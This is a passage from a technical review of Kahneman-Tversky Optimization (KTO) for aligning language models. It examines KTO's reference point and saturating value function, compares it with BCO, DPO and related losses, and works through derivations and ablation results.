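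Such losses existed before KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad text, as one of the first methods to align language models using a binary signal. They did not test it because earlier work had found that it performed worse than conditional SFT, one of their baselines.

### Training on good examples only

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on desirable answers alone, the same data that SFT would use. With $\beta = 0.01$, KTO scored very close to SFT, with 1.5 against 1.0 on GSM8K, 33.4 against 33.2 on BBH, and 29.6 against 29.7 on average.

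The gradient explains why. For a desirable answer at a distance $d = r_\theta - z_0$ from the reference point, KTO multiplies the SFT gradient by

$$\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta d)\big)$$

When $\beta d$ is small, this factor is close to $\lambda_D\beta/4$ for every answer, so KTO pushes up all the good answers about equally, as SFT does. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor for an answer 10 nats above the reference point is only 0.25% below its maximum. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 21% below, so KTO starts to push up answers the policy has not yet learned more than those it has.

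With $\beta = 0.1$, good-only KTO averaged 31.1, but its whole lead over SFT came from GSM8K, where it scored 12.5. On the other five benchmarks combined, it did slightly worse than SFT. The SFT model in this comparison is clearly different from the one in the main ablation table, which scored 39.0 on GSM8K, and the paper does not name its base model, so it is impossible to calculate how much of KTO's usual gain comes from bad examples. Still, the saturating value function and the reference point did little for KTO when it had no bad answers to learn from.

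*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that bad examples might be especially valuable because an "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of possible answers, while a "desirable" label only weakly indicates one acceptable answer among very many. On this view, KTO's loss-averse weighting is appropriate because negative feedback carries more information, regardless of human psychology. But standard KTO weights the two classes equally, so most of KTO's results did not use loss-averse weighting. The argument also overstates what one label does, because the KTO update lowers the probability of a single answer, and how far this spreads to similar answers depends on the model.

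### A bound from binary classification

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explained learning from good and bad labels without prospect theory. They started with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer is good, using the implied reward as its score. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), builds on this loss.

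They prove that BCE is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Write $a = \beta r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $b = \beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the scaled rewards of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Then

$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b) = \log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big)$$

The DPO loss for the same two answers is

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) = \log\big(1+e^{b-a}\big)$$

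The BCE expression has two extra terms inside the logarithm, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$. Both are positive, so BCE is always larger than the DPO loss. For example, when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, BCE is 0.627 and the DPO loss is 0.127.

Pushing BCE towards zero therefore pushes the DPO loss towards zero too. The classifier never compares two answers, but it can only succeed by scoring good answers above bad ones, which is also what DPO trains a model to do. This is a simple explanation of why single labels can replace pairs, and it requires no assumptions about how people value gains and losses.

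However, the bound does not make the two losses equivalent. DPO depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so its loss stays at 0.127 if the good answer's reward becomes −3 and the bad answer's becomes −5. BCE rises to 3.06 because it also pushes the good answer's reward to be positive. Jung and colleagues reduce the gap between the losses by subtracting a shared constant from the rewards, which gives BCO its own reference point.

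The theorem does not cover KTO directly. KTO's loss is bounded and DPO's is not, so KTO's cannot always be the larger one. If the model ranks the answers badly, with $a = -2$ and $b = 2$, the DPO loss is 4.02 while KTO's, with equal class weights and a reference point of zero, is 1.76. But the same kind of algebra gives KTO a bound on a different pairwise loss:

$$1-\sigma(a-b) \;<\; \big[1-\sigma(a)\big] + \sigma(b)$$

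To check this, set $U = e^{-a}$ and $V = e^{b}$. The right side minus the left is then

$$\frac{U + V + UV + U^2V^2}{(1+U)(1+V)(1+UV)}$$

which is always positive. The right side of the inequality is KTO's loss on the two answers. The left side is the probability of the bad answer winning, according to the choice model that RLHF and DPO use. If both answers have the same reference point, it cancels in $a-b$ and the inequality still holds. So KTO with equal class weights also has a plain interpretation: it minimizes an upper bound on the probability of ranking two answers the wrong way round.

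*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion starting from KTO. It applies KTO to a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and finds that the loss reduces to something like BCE with a reference point and class weights added. The paper calls KTO a "prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression". That description seems right, but the case for the prospect-theoretic additions still depends on their results.

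In experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on two paired datasets, Jung and colleagues found that plain BCE, without a reference point, beat SFT in every setting but generally fell short of DPO.

### Why the prompts have to match

The bound compares a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Unpaired data may contain no such pair, but the argument still works if the prompts with good answers and the prompts with bad answers have the same distribution. BCE is the sum of two averages, one over good answers and one over bad answers. If both averages cover the same mix of prompts, the total is the same as if every prompt had one answer of each kind.

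If the good and bad answers come from different mixes of prompts, BCE instead bounds a loss that compares answers to different prompts. These comparisons measure answer quality poorly because the prompt-dependent term in DPO's derivation no longer cancels.

Suppose a chatbot gets most of its positive feedback on recipes and most of its negative feedback on tax questions. Training can lower the loss by making the recorded recipe answers more likely and the recorded tax answers less likely, even if the model learns nothing about what makes either kind of answer good. Real feedback could easily look like this, since models handle some kinds of request better than others.

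The repair is to weight each bad example by a density ratio,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of prompts in the good and bad data. For any function $f$ of the prompt,

$$\sum_x p_-(x)\,w(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x p_+(x)\,f(x)$$

so the weighted bad data have the same mix of prompts as the good data. If recipes make up 80% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones, with tax questions making up the rest, a bad recipe gets a weight of 4 and a bad tax answer a weight of 0.25. Developers can estimate the ratio with a classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether an example belongs to the good or the bad set. The method cannot help with a kind of prompt that never appears in the bad data, because there is nothing to weight.

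KTO's class weights cannot correct a mismatch between the good and bad prompts. They multiply the loss on every bad example by the same number, which changes the balance between the classes but not the mix of prompts within each class.

This also limits what the one-answer-per-prompt runs can show. If the answer to keep was chosen at random, those runs removed the pairs but left good and bad answers with the same distribution of prompts. The same is true when Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discard up to 90% of the good answers. The classification account then predicts success in both tests. Jung and colleagues did not systematically vary the mix of prompts, so their results do not show how much a mismatch hurts in practice.

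### Comparisons on rated answers

Jung and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each prompt has two answers with separate helpfulness ratings. They labeled an answer good if its rating was 4 and bad if it was 3 or lower, so the label no longer depended on how the answer compared with the other one for the same prompt. For DPO, they paired the higher-rated answer with the lower-rated one. They left out prompts whose two answers had equal ratings.

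The prompts for good and bad answers were slightly mismatched. No prompt could have two good answers, because equal ratings were excluded. Since 38.65% of the answers were good, about 77% of the prompts had one good and one bad answer, and the other 23% had two bad ones.

The comparison also included Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), another loss with no basis in prospect theory. Like BCO, NCA applies the log of the logistic function to individual rewards, but it needs several answers to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, averaged over three training seeds, and Arena-Hard win rates.

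| Starting model | Benchmark | Start | DPO | KTO | NCA | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.9 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 47.7 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 50.6 |

BCO and NCA both beat KTO in all four rows. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama, BCO led KTO by 5.2 points, far more than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.2 for BCO and 0.8 for KTO). The Arena-Hard leads are less certain because each score has an interval of about 2 points either way.

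However, the comparison may have been unfair to KTO. According to its appendix, the paper corrected for class imbalance on HelpSteer2 by setting $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad examples, to 1.58, even though bad examples were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint for $\lambda_D$, the weight on good examples, the correction worsened the imbalance and gave the bad examples about 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones. For BCO, the paper balanced the data by repeating good examples. The KTO models in the table also trained at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate that KTO's developers recommend.

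So these results show that losses derived from classification can use the same kind of feedback and perform competitively with DPO, but they do not establish that BCO is the better loss.

### When the bad examples are not really bad

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, tested KTO and BCO on data further from the original setting. They wanted a model to write like a particular user, so they used that user's past writing as good examples and other users' responses to different prompts as bad ones.

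All the user-specific methods started with the same Mistral-7B model and an adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) trained on the general task with other people's data. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. C-BPO is the method the paper introduces.

| Task | Starting adapter | SFT on the user's data | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
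|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO both scored below SFT on all five tasks. On headlines and titles, they also scored below the starting model. The results were mostly the same on a second measure, ROUGE-L, except that KTO and BCO beat SFT on abstracts. Class imbalance cannot explain the poor results, because the experiment used equal numbers of good and bad examples.

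Ma and colleagues blame the labels. Another user's headline is usually a perfectly good headline, so a model that learns to avoid it also learns to avoid things that every good headline needs. Their correction comes from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics for data with some known positives and a remainder that mixes positives and negatives. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the other users' writing is effectively good for the target user. If $R^-$ is the average loss from treating examples as bad, then

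$$R^-_{\text{others}} = \alpha R^-_{\text{good}} + (1-\alpha) R^-_{\text{bad}}$$

C-BPO estimates $R^-_{\text{good}}$ from the user's own writing and subtracts that part to recover $R^-_{\text{bad}}$. If the result is negative, C-BPO replaces it with zero to keep the model from overfitting. The fraction $\alpha$ is only a rough measure of shared style and content, estimated from embeddings (numerical representations) of users' histories.

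A further experiment supports their diagnosis. KTO and BCO did worse when the bad examples came from the users most similar to the target than when they came from randomly chosen users. If mismatched prompts were the main problem, both methods should have done better with similar users, assuming those users also had similar prompts. C-BPO helped in every group, and it needed a larger $\alpha$ when the other users were more similar to the target.

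The results also cast some doubt on the claim that KTO is robust to wrong labels. BCO keeps a strong gradient on examples that the policy contradicts, while KTO's gradient fades, so KTO should have an advantage when many labels are wrong. Yet KTO scored below BCO on every task and both measures. The main table has no error bars, and KTO may have needed a different learning rate. KTO's protection could also fail here because its gradient is largest when implied rewards are zero, as they all are at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model. KTO therefore learns from mislabelled examples at full strength until the policy has learned enough from the rest of the data to contradict them.

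## The reference point

A classifier that scores answers by their implied reward needs a threshold between good and bad. Plain binary cross-entropy (BCE) puts the threshold at zero, the implied reward of an answer whose probability training has not changed. In KTO, the threshold can move. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the others the model could have produced, so they set the threshold, which they call the reference point $z_0$, to the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs.

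### How KTO estimates it

KTO estimates that average from mismatched prompts and answers in the training data. Training software passes examples through the model in small groups, or microbatches. Within a microbatch, KTO gives each prompt the next prompt's answer, and the last prompt gets the first answer. An extra forward pass gives the implied rewards of these pairs, and every example in the microbatch shares the resulting estimate. With $m$ examples,

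$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

If four mismatched pairs have rewards of 3, −1, 6 and 4 nats, the estimate is their average, 3 nats. If the rewards are −6, −1, 2 and 1 nats, the average is −1, which is negative, so the estimate is zero.

Using the correctly matched answers would save the extra pass, but Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid them. Dataset builders have often picked these answers because they are clearly good or clearly bad, so their rewards are unusually far from zero.

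The result is a rough substitute for the KL divergence. The true divergence averages over the policy's own outputs and is never negative, whereas the mismatched answers come from the dataset. If $Q$ is the distribution of mismatched answers to a prompt, the expected average before clamping is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

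The estimate is positive only if training has made the answers taken from other prompts more likely. The policy is unlikely to answer a tax question with a recipe either before or after training, so the estimate can stay at zero even if the policy has drifted a long way. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate can also be too low if the policy learns to avoid an undesirable answer whatever the prompt. Clamping negative averages to zero raises the estimate. If the average varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the clamped estimate averages about 2 nats.

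The KTO paper defends the bias with a psychological analogy. It argues that people also don't see everything a model could produce, and would probably overweight outputs they had recently rated. But no annotator sees the recipe as an answer to the tax question. The analogy seems to justify a computational shortcut, which the paper calls "biased but convenient", rather than to have motivated it.

### How the reference point affects training

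KTO holds $z_0$ constant when it computes gradients, so the reference point appears only in the multiplier on each example's SFT gradient, $\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,(1-\sigma(\beta d))$, where $d = r_\theta - z_0$. It can therefore change the size of an example's gradient but not its direction. The multiplier is largest when the implied reward equals $z_0$ and falls off equally on both sides. The table gives the multiplier at $\beta = 0.1$ as a percentage of its maximum.

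| $z_0$ (nats) | Desirable, $r = 1$ | Desirable, $r = 20$ | Undesirable, $r = -20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 45.3% | 100% | 7.1% |

Early in training, when most rewards are near zero, the exact value of $z_0$ hardly matters. Moving it from 0 to 5 nats lowers the weight of a desirable example with $r = 1$ by about 4%, while moving it to 20 nats cuts the weight by more than half. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step because smaller groups give a poor KL estimate, but at the default $\beta$ an error of a few nats has little effect on examples with rewards near zero.

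The reference point matters more once the rewards of desirable and undesirable answers have moved apart. Raising it from zero to $z_0$ increases the weight of every answer whose implied reward is above $z_0/2$ and lowers the weight of every answer below that. Desirable answers that the policy has learned therefore keep contributing to the gradient, while undesirable answers that it has learned to avoid saturate sooner. With rewards of 20 and −20, a reference point of 5 nats gives the desirable answer about twice the weight of the undesirable one, and a reference point of 20 gives it 14 times the weight. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 2 or 14 with $z_0 = 0$ would produce the same ratios, so $z_0$ also acts as a class weight that changes during training.

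A toy case shows the asymmetry without any estimation error. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* works out KTO for a classifier with two possible outputs and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives one output a probability $p$, then $r = \log 2p$ and

$$r - z_0 = \log 2p - \big[p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)\big] = (1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

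As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, this distance peaks at only 0.28 nats and then returns to zero, because an output that the policy nearly always gives is the average output. As $p$ falls towards zero, the distance goes to minus infinity. With the exact KL divergence as the reference point, only the weight on an undesirable output saturates in this case.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' remark that $z_0$ "exists purely to control the loss saturation" describes the reference point better than their intuition about how it affects learning. They argue that if the policy raises the reward of a desirable answer in a blunt way, the KL term rises too and "no progress is made", so the policy has to learn what specifically makes the answer desirable. That would make sense if the gradient passed through $z_0$, because the update would then include a term that pushed the divergence down. With $z_0$ held constant,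 the loss may stop falling, but the example keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. A reference point that rises with the reward keeps the example's weight high, which prolongs the blunt update.

### Fixing the reference point at zero

In their 2024 ablations on Zephyr-β-SFT, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one version of KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero and another without a reference model.

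| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | KTO, $z_0 = 0$ | KTO, no reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
| BBH | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 36.5 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 36.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Average | 36.1 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

Fixing $z_0$ at zero lowered GSM8K by 4.0 points, BBH by 3.6 and AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4. The GSM8K drop is less than one standard error if the test had 200 questions. The AlpacaEval 2 drop is also well within sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for a difference between two scores on its 805 prompts. The BBH drop is harder to judge without knowing how many of the benchmark's roughly 6,500 questions the evaluation used. It would be about four standard errors with all of them, but only 1.6 standard errors with 1,000.

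All six scores fell, but they all come from the same two training runs, and one slightly unlucky run could lower several scores at once. The probability of this happening by chance is therefore higher than the 1 in 64 expected if each benchmark were an independent coin toss. I'd guess the moving reference point helped a little in this setup, but a repeat with different seeds could easily show no effect.

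KTO kept most of its advantage over DPO when the reference point was fixed at $z_0 = 0$. It still beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K, 4.9 on BBH and 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Fixing the reference point lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH about as much as training on only one answer per prompt did.

The small drop in performance may come from a change in weighting rather than from the reference point as such. Setting $z_0$ to zero removes the extra weight that a positive $z_0$ gives to desirable answers, so a version with $z_0 = 0$ and a slightly higher $\lambda_D$ might recover the difference. The paper does not report such a run or how large $z_0$ became during training.

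The ablation also doesn't remove reference dependence. With $z_0 = 0$, an answer still counts as a gain if training has made it more likely and as a loss if training has made it less likely. The reference point is then the status quo, the usual choice in prospect theory. So the experiment compares two reference points, and even a large drop in performance would show only that average drift is a better one than the status quo.

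Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $z_0$ to zero instead of estimating it, which saves computation, if SFT has already trained the model on the same answers that KTO will treat as desirable and the SFT model serves as the reference model. They expect the estimate to approach zero quickly in that case, because the policy has already learned the desirable answers and KTO mostly takes probability away from undesirable ones and spreads it over many others. They consider the estimate necessary if there was no SFT, or if SFT used other data.

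This advice fits the ablation, because Zephyr-β-SFT was trained on a different dataset, UltraChat. But in the Pythia and Llama comparisons, the SFT targets were a subset of the preferred answers, so $z_0$ was probably close to zero and contributed little to KTO's ties with DPO. Fixing $z_0$ at zero would be most informative for KTO without SFT, where KTO's lead over DPO was clearest, but the paper doesn't include that ablation.

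### Removing the reference model

The reference model is a separate component from the reference point, and removing it changes the implied reward itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this to save memory. They assumed a reference model that gives all $N$ possible outputs the same probability, so that $r_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log N$ and $z_0 = \log N - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's outputs. The difference is

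$$r_\theta - z_0 = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $H$, which appears to be a slip.)

Without a frozen reference model, an answer counts as a gain if the policy gives it a higher probability than a typical output, regardless of how training has changed that probability. Unusual answers can therefore start out saturated, whereas a reference model would start every answer at an implied reward of zero and close to full weight. An answer could be 100 nats less likely than a typical output simply because it is much longer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would get about 0.02% of the maximum weight.

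The version without a reference model scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, 6.0 and 1.0 points below full KTO. Its average is higher than the $z_0 = 0$ version's, but only because of TyDiQA. These scores used $\lambda_D = 1.75$. Values of 1.5 and 2.0 lowered GSM8K and BBH by several points, so the table shows the best of at least three settings on the same benchmarks. The paper says this version "strictly outperforms" ORPO, which also uses no reference model, but ORPO did better on TyDiQA (38.5 against 36.8) and tied on HumanEval.

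So KTO can work without comparing the policy to an earlier version of itself, though less reliably. This result provides little evidence about the role of $z_0$, because this version of KTO still subtracts a changing reference point.

### A threshold halfway between good and bad

BCO also subtracts a moving number from the rewards, for a purely statistical reason. Jung and colleagues wanted to tighten BCE's bound on the DPO loss. For a good answer with scaled reward $a$ and a bad answer with scaled reward $b$, the gap between the two losses comes from the terms $e^{-a} + e^{b}$. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because it depends only on $a - b$, but turns the extra terms into

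$$g(\delta) = e^{\delta - a} + e^{b - \delta}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g'(\delta) = e^{\delta - a} - e^{b - \delta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta - a = b - \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The best threshold is the midpoint between the good and bad rewards. Substituting it into the BCE loss gives

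$$\log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + 2e^{(b-a)/2}\big) = 2\log\big(1 + e^{-(a-b)/2}\big) = -2\log\sigma\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)$$

This is twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ halved. A classification loss that scores two answers separately is therefore equivalent to a pairwise loss when the threshold is their midpoint. In the earlier example with scaled rewards of −3 and −5, subtracting their midpoint, −4, reduces BCE from 3.06 to 0.627.

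Unpaired data have no midpoint for each pair, so BCO uses the midpoint of the two class averages,

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\beta r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\beta r_\theta]\big)$$

and smooths it with a moving average. A statistician would choose the same threshold to separate two equally common groups with normally distributed scores and equal variances. Ma and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that the shift keeps gradients informative across the examples.

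The midpoint also suits KTO's own loss, which bounds the probability of ranking a pair the wrong way round. With a shared threshold, that bound is $\sigma(\delta - a) + \sigma(b - \delta)$, and the midpoint minimises it whenever the pair is in the right order. (For a pair in the wrong order, the midpoint maximises it.)

KTO's $z_0$ can differ considerably from the midpoint, partly because it can't be negative. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of good answers by 30 nats and that of bad answers by 50. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0$ at zero, its minimum, KTO gives the good answers 18% of the maximum weight and the bad ones 3%. A reference point at the midpoint of −40 would give both 79%.

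An earlier version of the BCO paper tested the shift on paired data, where good and bad answers share the same prompts, so differences in prompts cannot affect the comparison. Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, after SFT on the preferred answers, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the SFT models. Adding the shift to BCE improved the win rate with both models on both datasets, by a margin they describe as significant. BCE with the shift beat DPO in two of the four cases, StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved on SFT by about half as much as DPO did.

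The comparison between BCE with and without the shift supports the idea that a moving threshold helps, because nothing else changed. KTO's weak result on Anthropic-HH is harder to attribute to $z_0$, since KTO also has a different value function. The learning rate may also have mattered. All the methods ran at $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that KTO's developers recommend, although Hugging Face advises against going above $10^{-6}$ for most models at this $\beta$.

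On more realistic data, built from ratings of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, the shift had a smaller effect. Plain BCE won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and BCE with the shift won 13.8%, an improvement Jung and colleagues do not consider significant. Reweighting the bad examples to match the good prompts raised the rate to 14.8% alone and to 16.2% when combined with the shift.

A shared threshold also doesn't repair a mismatch between the prompts that have good answers and those that have bad ones, because it subtracts the same number for every prompt. The earlier version varied this mismatch, though the later experiments on rated answers did not. Jung and colleagues took the unmatched good answers from one group of tasks and the unmatched bad answers from another, then changed the share of the data that had both kinds of answer to each prompt. When that share was a quarter, KTO and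 BCE with the shift fell below the SFT model on the task that supplied the extra bad answers, while BCO with its prompt reweighting stayed above it.

A defender of prospect theory could argue that the midpoint also fits the theory. The HALO definition lets the reference point be the expected reward over any distribution of comparison answers, and an equal mixture of good and bad training answers is one such distribution. But because the theory permits both the KL divergence and the midpoint, it is less informative than the classification argument, which predicts the midpoint in advance.

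### Alternatives to the KL estimate since 2025

Later papers that use KTO often define $z_0$ differently. *MR-Align* and *ToolRec* (2026), which trains on-device assistants to suggest queries, average the KL divergence over the whole dataset, whereas the original definition has a separate value for each prompt. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) presents KTO with the average implied reward per token of the preferred answers in a batch as the reference point. Many preferred answers then always count as losses, because they fall below that average. Dividing by length also makes the rewards much smaller. A reward of 20 nats over 200 tokens becomes 0.1 nats per token, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the value function would be almost linear and it would hardly matter where the reference point was.

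*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), a paper on making models forget particular text, includes a KTO variant among its comparison methods that measures drift on a fixed answer, "I don't know". As the model drifts on that answer, the reference point rises and the push against the unwanted text weakens.

Other work keeps or drops $z_0$ for practical reasons. *Step-KTO* (2025), which gives feedback on each step of a maths solution, keeps it "to ensure balanced optimization", which fits its effect on the class weights. *PIPA* (2025), which derives its own loss from statistical estimation, criticises the pairing of random questions and answers for adding a step and slowing training. *LaneRoPE* (2026), a method for running several lines of reasoning in parallel, trains with KTO but leaves out $z_0$ to save computation and because the models start close to the one that generated the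 data. Hugging Face offers a version without the KL term as a standard option, for when the desirable answers are better than the model's usual output.

The strongest ablation of the reference point uses a diffusion language model. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several rounds, in no fixed order. It therefore has no simple formula for the probability of the whole answer. They instead estimated a lower bound on the log-probability by masking random parts of the answer and measuring how well the model restored them. Estimating KTO's $z_0$ this way would have taken a lot of compute, so they replaced it with the average reward of the batch, again with no gradient through it.

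They then compared this batch average with no baseline, at three settings. The table gives win rates over the starting model on kto-mix-14k, judged by GPT-4o mini.

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.6 | 65.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.4 | 64.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 55.5 | 64.8 | 9.3 |

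Their confidence interval for the best model implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 1.8 for a difference between two models. The gains are therefore about three to five standard errors, much clearer than anything in the original $z_0$ ablation. Each result still seems to come from a single training run, but the effect appeared at all three settings.

Jindal and colleagues explain the gain as noise reduction. Let $v$ be the variance of each reward estimate and $c$ the covariance between the estimates for two examples in the same batch. Without a baseline, the noise in each score has variance $v$. Subtracting the average of $m$ rewards reduces it to

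$$\frac{m-1}{m}(v - c)$$

and they prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch does better. But the reduction is small unless the estimates have correlated errors. They did not share random masks between examples, so $c$ should be near zero, and with their batch size of 8 the variance falls by only an eighth. It's hard to see how that alone could add 5 to 9 points.

Their other explanation, that centring the rewards keeps examples away from the flat ends of the logistic function, seems more likely. If training moves the rewards of good and bad answers up or down together, a fixed reference point leaves many examples saturated, while a batch average moves with the rewards. Saturation should be worse at a higher $\beta$ or a higher learning rate. The gain was larger in both cases, but the differences between the gains are within sampling error.

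The batch average is also very close to BCO's threshold, because the average of all the rewards is the midpoint of the two class averages when half the examples are good. The two classes in kto-mix-14k should be roughly equal in size, since it is the unpaired counterpart of a dataset of preference pairs. The best evidence for a moving reference point therefore comes from one that uses the matched answers Ethayarajh and colleagues chose to avoid, and Jindal and colleagues justify it without psychology. Their ablation did not include KTO's mismatched-pair estimate, so it cannot show whether that estimate would have worked as well.

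## The saturating value function

The reference point determines where an example gets its largest gradient, and the value function determines how quickly the gradient shrinks on either side. To compare value functions of different shapes, let $u$ measure how strongly the policy agrees with a label, with $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ for a desirable answer and $u = \beta(z_0 - r_\theta)$ for an undesirable one. The gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability then scales with $\lambda_y\,\beta\,v'(u)$, where $v'$ is the slope of the value function.

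| Value function | Shape | Slope at $u=-4$ | Slope at $u=0$ | Slope at $u=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\sigma(u)$ | S-shaped | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(u)$ | Concave everywhere | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Identity, $u$ | Straight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the default $\beta$ of 0.1, a $u$ of 4 is a distance of 40 nats. The policy has already learned a desirable answer at $u = 4$, and both curved functions give it almost no weight. The policy has made a desirable answer at $u = -4$ much less likely, contrary to its label. The logistic function gives this answer almost no weight either, while the log-sigmoid gives it nearly the largest weight it can. The identity function gives the same weight at every $u$.

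In prospect theory's terms, the logistic function is risk-averse in gains and risk-seeking in losses, as most people are. The log-sigmoid, which is also DPO's value function, is risk-averse in both, and the identity function is risk-neutral.

### Replacing the logistic function

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO with each of these functions in their 2024 ablations on Zephyr-β-SFT.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | KTO (logistic) | KTO (log-sigmoid) | KTO (identity) |
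|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 43.2 | 6.1 |
| TyDiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 | 29.7 |

The log-sigmoid version lost 9.4 points on BBH, 11.0 on GSM8K and 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2. These drops are much clearer than those from fixing the reference point at zero. The GSM8K drop is 2.2 standard errors if the test had 200 questions, the AlpacaEval 2 drop is a little over three, and the BBH drop is at least four if the evaluation used 1,000 or more of the benchmark's questions. However, each version was trained only once.

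With DPO's value function, KTO scored within 1 point of DPO on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they differed by 2.5 points. KTO's weakness on TyDiQA also disappeared. In this setup, the shape of the value function seems to account for most of the difference between KTO and DPO, both where KTO does better and where it does worse.

The identity version fell to 6.1 on BBH but beat DPO on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. Without BBH, its average would be 34.4, almost the same as DPO's 34.5. Many BBH tasks offer only a few possible answers, so even a model that guessed should score well above 6.1. The model most likely stopped giving its answers in the form the test expects, since a general loss of reasoning ability should have hurt GSM8K too.

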